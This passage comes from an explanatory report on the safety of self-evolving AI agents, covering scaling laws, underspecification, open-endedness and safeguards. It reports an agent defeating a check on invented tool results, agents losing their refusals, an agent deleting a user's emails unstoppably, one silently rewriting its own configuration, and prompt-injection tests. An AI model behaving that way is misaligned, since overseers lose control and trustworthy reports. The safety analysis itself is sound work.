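Reminders are meant to correct an agent's behaviour after it has changed. Shao and colleagues also tried retraining a language model for safety after its self-training, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent but did not restore it to its original level. They propose, but have not tested, scanning each new tool for weaknesses before the agent stores it and having a language model check it again before each reuse.

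Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in the score that guides evolution, so that the search selects against unsafe variants. They tried this on a small scale when they attempted to reduce invented tool results, which produced both a partial fix and an agent that defeated the check. They also mention keeping one part of the system beyond the agent's reach, where it can evaluate the rest and stop it.

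Self-modification does not always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their own basic instructions. The researchers then gave the file rewritten by one agent, based on MiniMax-M2.1, to agents based on four models, including MiniMax-M2.1 itself. They tested these agents on 30 web pages with hidden instructions intended to misuse the agent.

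| Model | Attacks that succeeded with the original file (%) | With the rewritten file (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 33 |

For the first two models, the improvement is a single attack out of 30. The larger drops for the other two suggest that instructions written by one model can also protect another. The agents' reading probably explains the improvement, since 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts were about safety. The agents' original instructions also mattered. Agents that began with strict safety instructions tended to leave their files unchanged, while those with moderate or lax instructions rewrote theirs more readily.

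## Why selected behaviour is hard to predict, and what that means for safety

Some coding agents became better at programming but less likely to refuse harmful requests, and their benchmark scores did not show the change in refusals. Anyone who wants to rely on a selected agent would like to predict its score, its strategy, and how it will act with a new partner or in a new environment. Developers can sometimes predict the score quite precisely while knowing almost nothing about the agent's strategy or how it will act in new situations.

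### Forecasting the score

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes on two board games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a grid to get four in a line. In Pentago, players need five in a line and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events. They then rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents through matches.

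Playing strength followed a *power law*, which means that multiplying the network's size by some factor always multiplied strength by the same amount. For Connect Four, the law gives

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + (size of B ÷ size of A)^0.88)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The exponent for Pentago was 0.87. A similar law with an exponent of 0.55 described the effect of training computation in both games, provided that each network had the best size for its budget. The formulas give these expected scores for the better-equipped Connect Four agent:

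| Advantage | Twice as much (%) | Ten times as much (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 65 | 88 |
| Training computation | 59 | 78 |

A developer could therefore fit the law to small agents that take little compute to train, and estimate how strong a larger one will be. The trend levels off only near perfect play.

Neumann and Gros warn that Elo ratings can mislead when all the rated players share a narrow set of strategies. To check for this, they recalculated the Connect Four ratings using only games involving a perfect solver or deliberately weakened versions of it. The exponent hardly changed, but no such solver exists for full-sized Go.

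The law can also fail without warning. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that strength in checkers and in Oware, another board game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted further improvement. Pieces leave the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions are common in the training data but matter little, because a simple search can handle them. The largest Oware networks judged them more accurately than smaller networks did, but judged the openings less accurately. The biggest network had learned the openings early in training and then partly forgotten them. Neumann and Gros think this forgetting could explain the decline in strength, though removing the late positions from the training data does not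 prevent the decline.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even where the power law holds, it describes only how often an agent wins. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) measured how much behaviour varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. They trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks, ten times with each of two algorithms. Both algorithms reached high scores, but their policies often chose very different actions in the same situation. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one policy started with a small hop, another walked, and a third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

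The researchers found a way to reduce this variation. Each run trains two networks that estimate how good an action is. Where the two disagree, the method makes the policy's actions more random, so that it doesn't settle early on an arbitrary preference. This reduced the measured difference between runs about a hundredfold, with little or no loss of score at moderate settings. At the strictest setting, one algorithm lost about 5 per cent of its score and the other more than 10 per cent.

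With this method, all three cheetahs began with a wide jump. Nobody could have predicted the jump, but after watching one run, a developer would know what to expect from the next. Without such consistency, developers may learn little about a retrained policy from a safety test of its predecessor.

Differences between runs can also stay hidden until the surroundings change. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents, differing only in their random seed, to reach a yellow line in a small maze. They then replaced the line with a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents headed for the line and others for the gem, and most navigated as well as before.

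A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either colour. Agents that relied on green probably went for the green line, while those that relied on red went for the gem. Both methods earned the same reward in training. This is called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training process that could return many models which do about equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere.

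Some outcomes are so rare that a few training runs will probably miss them. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If such an agent appears once in 500 runs, ten runs have a 2 per cent chance of producing one, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 1,500 runs. These agents learned alone, but self-play has the same problem whenever several strategies earn the same reward, as in the lever game.

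### When the partner or the world changes

A developer who watches only self-play results can miss a serious failure. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes agents that continued to win about half of their games against each other, as evenly matched players should, while their win rate against opponents that moved at random collapsed to 21.6 per cent. Mixing other opponents into the training corrected this in a later version, which did clearly better than chance across ten runs.

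Some of an agent's conventions may still be predictable. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared five training runs in a game with hints and discards. The runs agreed on the common conventions and differed greatly only in rare categories, each of which made up less than 1 per cent of plays. This agreement is reassuring for an average game, but not when an opponent can bring about a rare situation on purpose, as KataGo's attackers did.

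### The case against vetting open-ended systems in advance

All of these agents had a fixed task. Some researchers want *open-ended* systems, which continue to produce new behaviours, programs or discoveries without a final goal. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that nobody can establish in advance that such a system is safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

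1. An open-ended system continually produces results that are novel and learnable to an observer.
2. "Novel" means that if the observer stops learning today, there will always be later results that the observer predicts less well.
3. If people cannot predict a result, they cannot judge beforehand whether it will be harmful.
4. A safety test covers only what the system produces now. Later results may exceed the acceptable risk even if everything so far has stayed below it.
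5. A fixed reward gives some basis for prediction, because a trained agent is more likely to do things that earn a high reward. An open-ended system has no such anchor, and its designers often reward it for being different.
6. One test before deployment is therefore not enough, and researchers need to develop continuing oversight before such systems come into wide use.

The second premise is true by definition, so the question is which real systems fit the definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give the definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* and point out that existing systems may fit it only for a time. In one of their examples, an agent called AdA trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its novelty began to level off after about a month.

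The third premise is the weakest. We can know the worst a system can do without knowing what it will do next. Nobody can predict every move of a superhuman Go program, but the worst result of a bad move is a lost game. A coding agent with internet access has no such limit. The harm a surprise can do depends on what the system can affect, which the definition of novelty leaves out.

"Learnable" also matters, because it means that an observer who sees more of the results gets better at predicting later ones. This is therefore an argument against relying on a single safety certificate, but it is compatible with continuing oversight, which Sheth and colleagues recommend.

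Some of their examples from practice support the argument better than others. In one, an agent built with the program OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after its memory system had dropped an instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. This failure was serious, but a lost instruction caused it, not a search for novelty. Another OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. That case fits the fourth premise well, because an earlier test would have examined an agent with different instructions.

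### How much a fixed reward helps

Hide-and-seek, Go and the Tartu driving simulator all had fixed rewards, but the trained agents still behaved unexpectedly. Players rode on boxes, KataGo failed to save rings of stones, and cars swerved around red lights. Box surfing and the swerve are what the fifth premise would lead us to expect, since both earned a high reward. But a reward does not determine which of many high-scoring behaviours an agent will learn, and it gives little guidance about how the agent will behave in situations that seldom arose in training.

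The line between the two kinds of system is also less clear than the argument suggests. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, as open-ended, even though it was rewarded only for winning. People who studied its games improved against it, but further training produced new policies that beat them again. Self-play can produce new behaviour under a fixed reward because the opponents change, as they did in hide-and-seek.

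With a fixed reward, designers can still extrapolate a score, as the scaling laws do, and search for unwanted behaviour that would score well. They lose both advantages if an agent can alter how its performance is measured. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that the usual mathematical guarantees for learning systems assume a task or an evaluator that the learner does not influence. An agent that writes its own tests or learns its own reward breaks that assumption. This seems a better reason for special caution than novelty alone.

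### Control, creativity and contained failures

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between controlling a search and allowing it to be creative. The designer of an open-ended search, like the regulator of an economy, sets incentives for a whole system and has only indirect influence on the results. The paper's main example is biological evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction yet led to people who care about justice, love and art. Much of what humans value came from departing from those incentives, so a search that permits no departures may also prevent good results.

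Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, and could inspect each generation before choosing the parents of the next. Cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the intended problem, and nobody could recall them. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, but they propose a way to measure predictability. Researchers would run a search for a while, copy its state, and continue each copy with a different random seed. If the copies end up behaving similarly, the early state is a useful guide to the outcome.

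Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot be endlessly novel, so superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, forming and testing new ideas of its own. This is a reason to want open-ended systems, but it does not show that they are safe, and Hughes and colleagues call for safety work alongside their development. They also argue that safety and usefulness partly coincide. If people can no longer understand a system's results, they can no longer learn from them, and the system is by definition no longer open-ended for human observers, though it may keep running.

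Another reply is that surprises are harmless where tests need few resources and failures stay contained. Box surfing used only some computing time, and the flicker in Thompson's circuit hurt nobody. Sheth and colleagues largely accept this, and would allow more exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine.

The reply works only if failures become visible during the test and do not spread afterwards. The coding agent that disabled the check for invented tool results met neither condition, since it looked perfect and would have become a parent of later agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the spread of failures a ratchet, because evolution favours more capable variants and their descendants keep the dangerous abilities. This account is too general, because selection can also remove abilities, as it did with the evolved predators' ability to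 avoid walls. That offers little reassurance, since an agent can lose its caution in the same way.

### Agents that are harmless one at a time

Testing agents separately can miss problems that arise between them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides these into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The cooks who blocked each other in *Overcooked* miscoordinated. The report's example of collusion is algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations. It also lists selection pressure among the contributing factors.

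Selection could produce collusion without anyone intending it. If each petrol station keeps whichever pricing program earns the most, and programs earn more when they avoid undercutting one another, then programs that keep prices high will spread. A high cross-play score is a success in Hanabi, but equally good coordination between competing petrol stations would be a warning sign, so testers need to decide beforehand whose interests the cooperation should serve.

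The number of combinations makes such problems hard to find. Twenty tools can form more than a million different sets, even ignoring the order in which an agent uses them and the other agents it meets. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* concludes that no evaluation can cover all the possibilities. But most combinations are probably harmless, and testers can focus on those that could do serious damage.

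### What each safeguard can reveal

Pairing an agent with unfamiliar partners can expose its private conventions, provided that the partners really differ. In a test in *PopGen* (2026), two agents had to meet at one of four landmarks. Each self-play policy settled on one landmark, and groups of four separately trained policies chose 2.8 different landmarks on average. In one group, all four policies chose the same landmark. *PopGen* calls this a collapse, but four policies that each picked a landmark at random would choose 2.7 different ones on average. The result shows that separate training does nothing to make policies choose different landmarks, so testers should check which conventions their partners use before they treat a good cross-play score as reassuring.

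A trained adversary can reveal a rare weakness like KataGo's, but a better adversary might find others. If the agent keeps changing, the test results also go out of date. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest attacking the whole process that produces new versions, for instance by placing it in environments designed to bring out unsafe behaviour.

Running a policy in several simulators can show that it depends on the details of one of them. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training in a crude simulator and testing in a more accurate one. The Tartu researchers found their cars' steering problem when they moved the cars from one simulator to another. This method cannot reveal problems caused by something that all the simulators leave out, such as the knee gears that broke in the football robots.

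Only physical trials can expose those omissions, but they are expensive. Ecoffet and colleagues note that researchers need a robot, a simulation of it, a physical copy of the simulated surroundings and some way to score the results. Experiments with many agents need many robots. Researchers can limit the damage by running trials in stages, for example by starting the robot at low speed in an enclosed hall and removing protections only after it has done well.

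A small number of trials leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a policy fails. After 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the policy tested, under the conditions of the test, and retraining may produce a different policy.

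Limiting what may vary reduces what the other tests have to cover, though it reveals nothing by itself. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) started its policies from an imitation of human drivers and penalised large departures from it. Policies from five separate runs did about as well when paired with one another as with copies of themselves. The paper attributes this to the shared starting point and the penalty, which made each run less likely to develop its own conventions. The same limits could also prevent a policy from finding a strategy better than anything people do.

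Designers can restrict which parts of itself an agent can rewrite. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent whose ordinary editing tools cannot change the files that contain its governing rules. Its operators can inspect and reverse changes using a record of every version. Switching to another language model requires an audit, because the new model might refuse fewer harmful requests even though the agent looks the same to its user.

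Another limit is to require every change to pass a statistical test. Ordinary tests accept too many useless changes if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* uses tests whose error rate stays below a set limit no matter how often one checks. These tests control only for what they measure, so the evolved workflow that refused far fewer harmful requests would have passed a test of programming alone.
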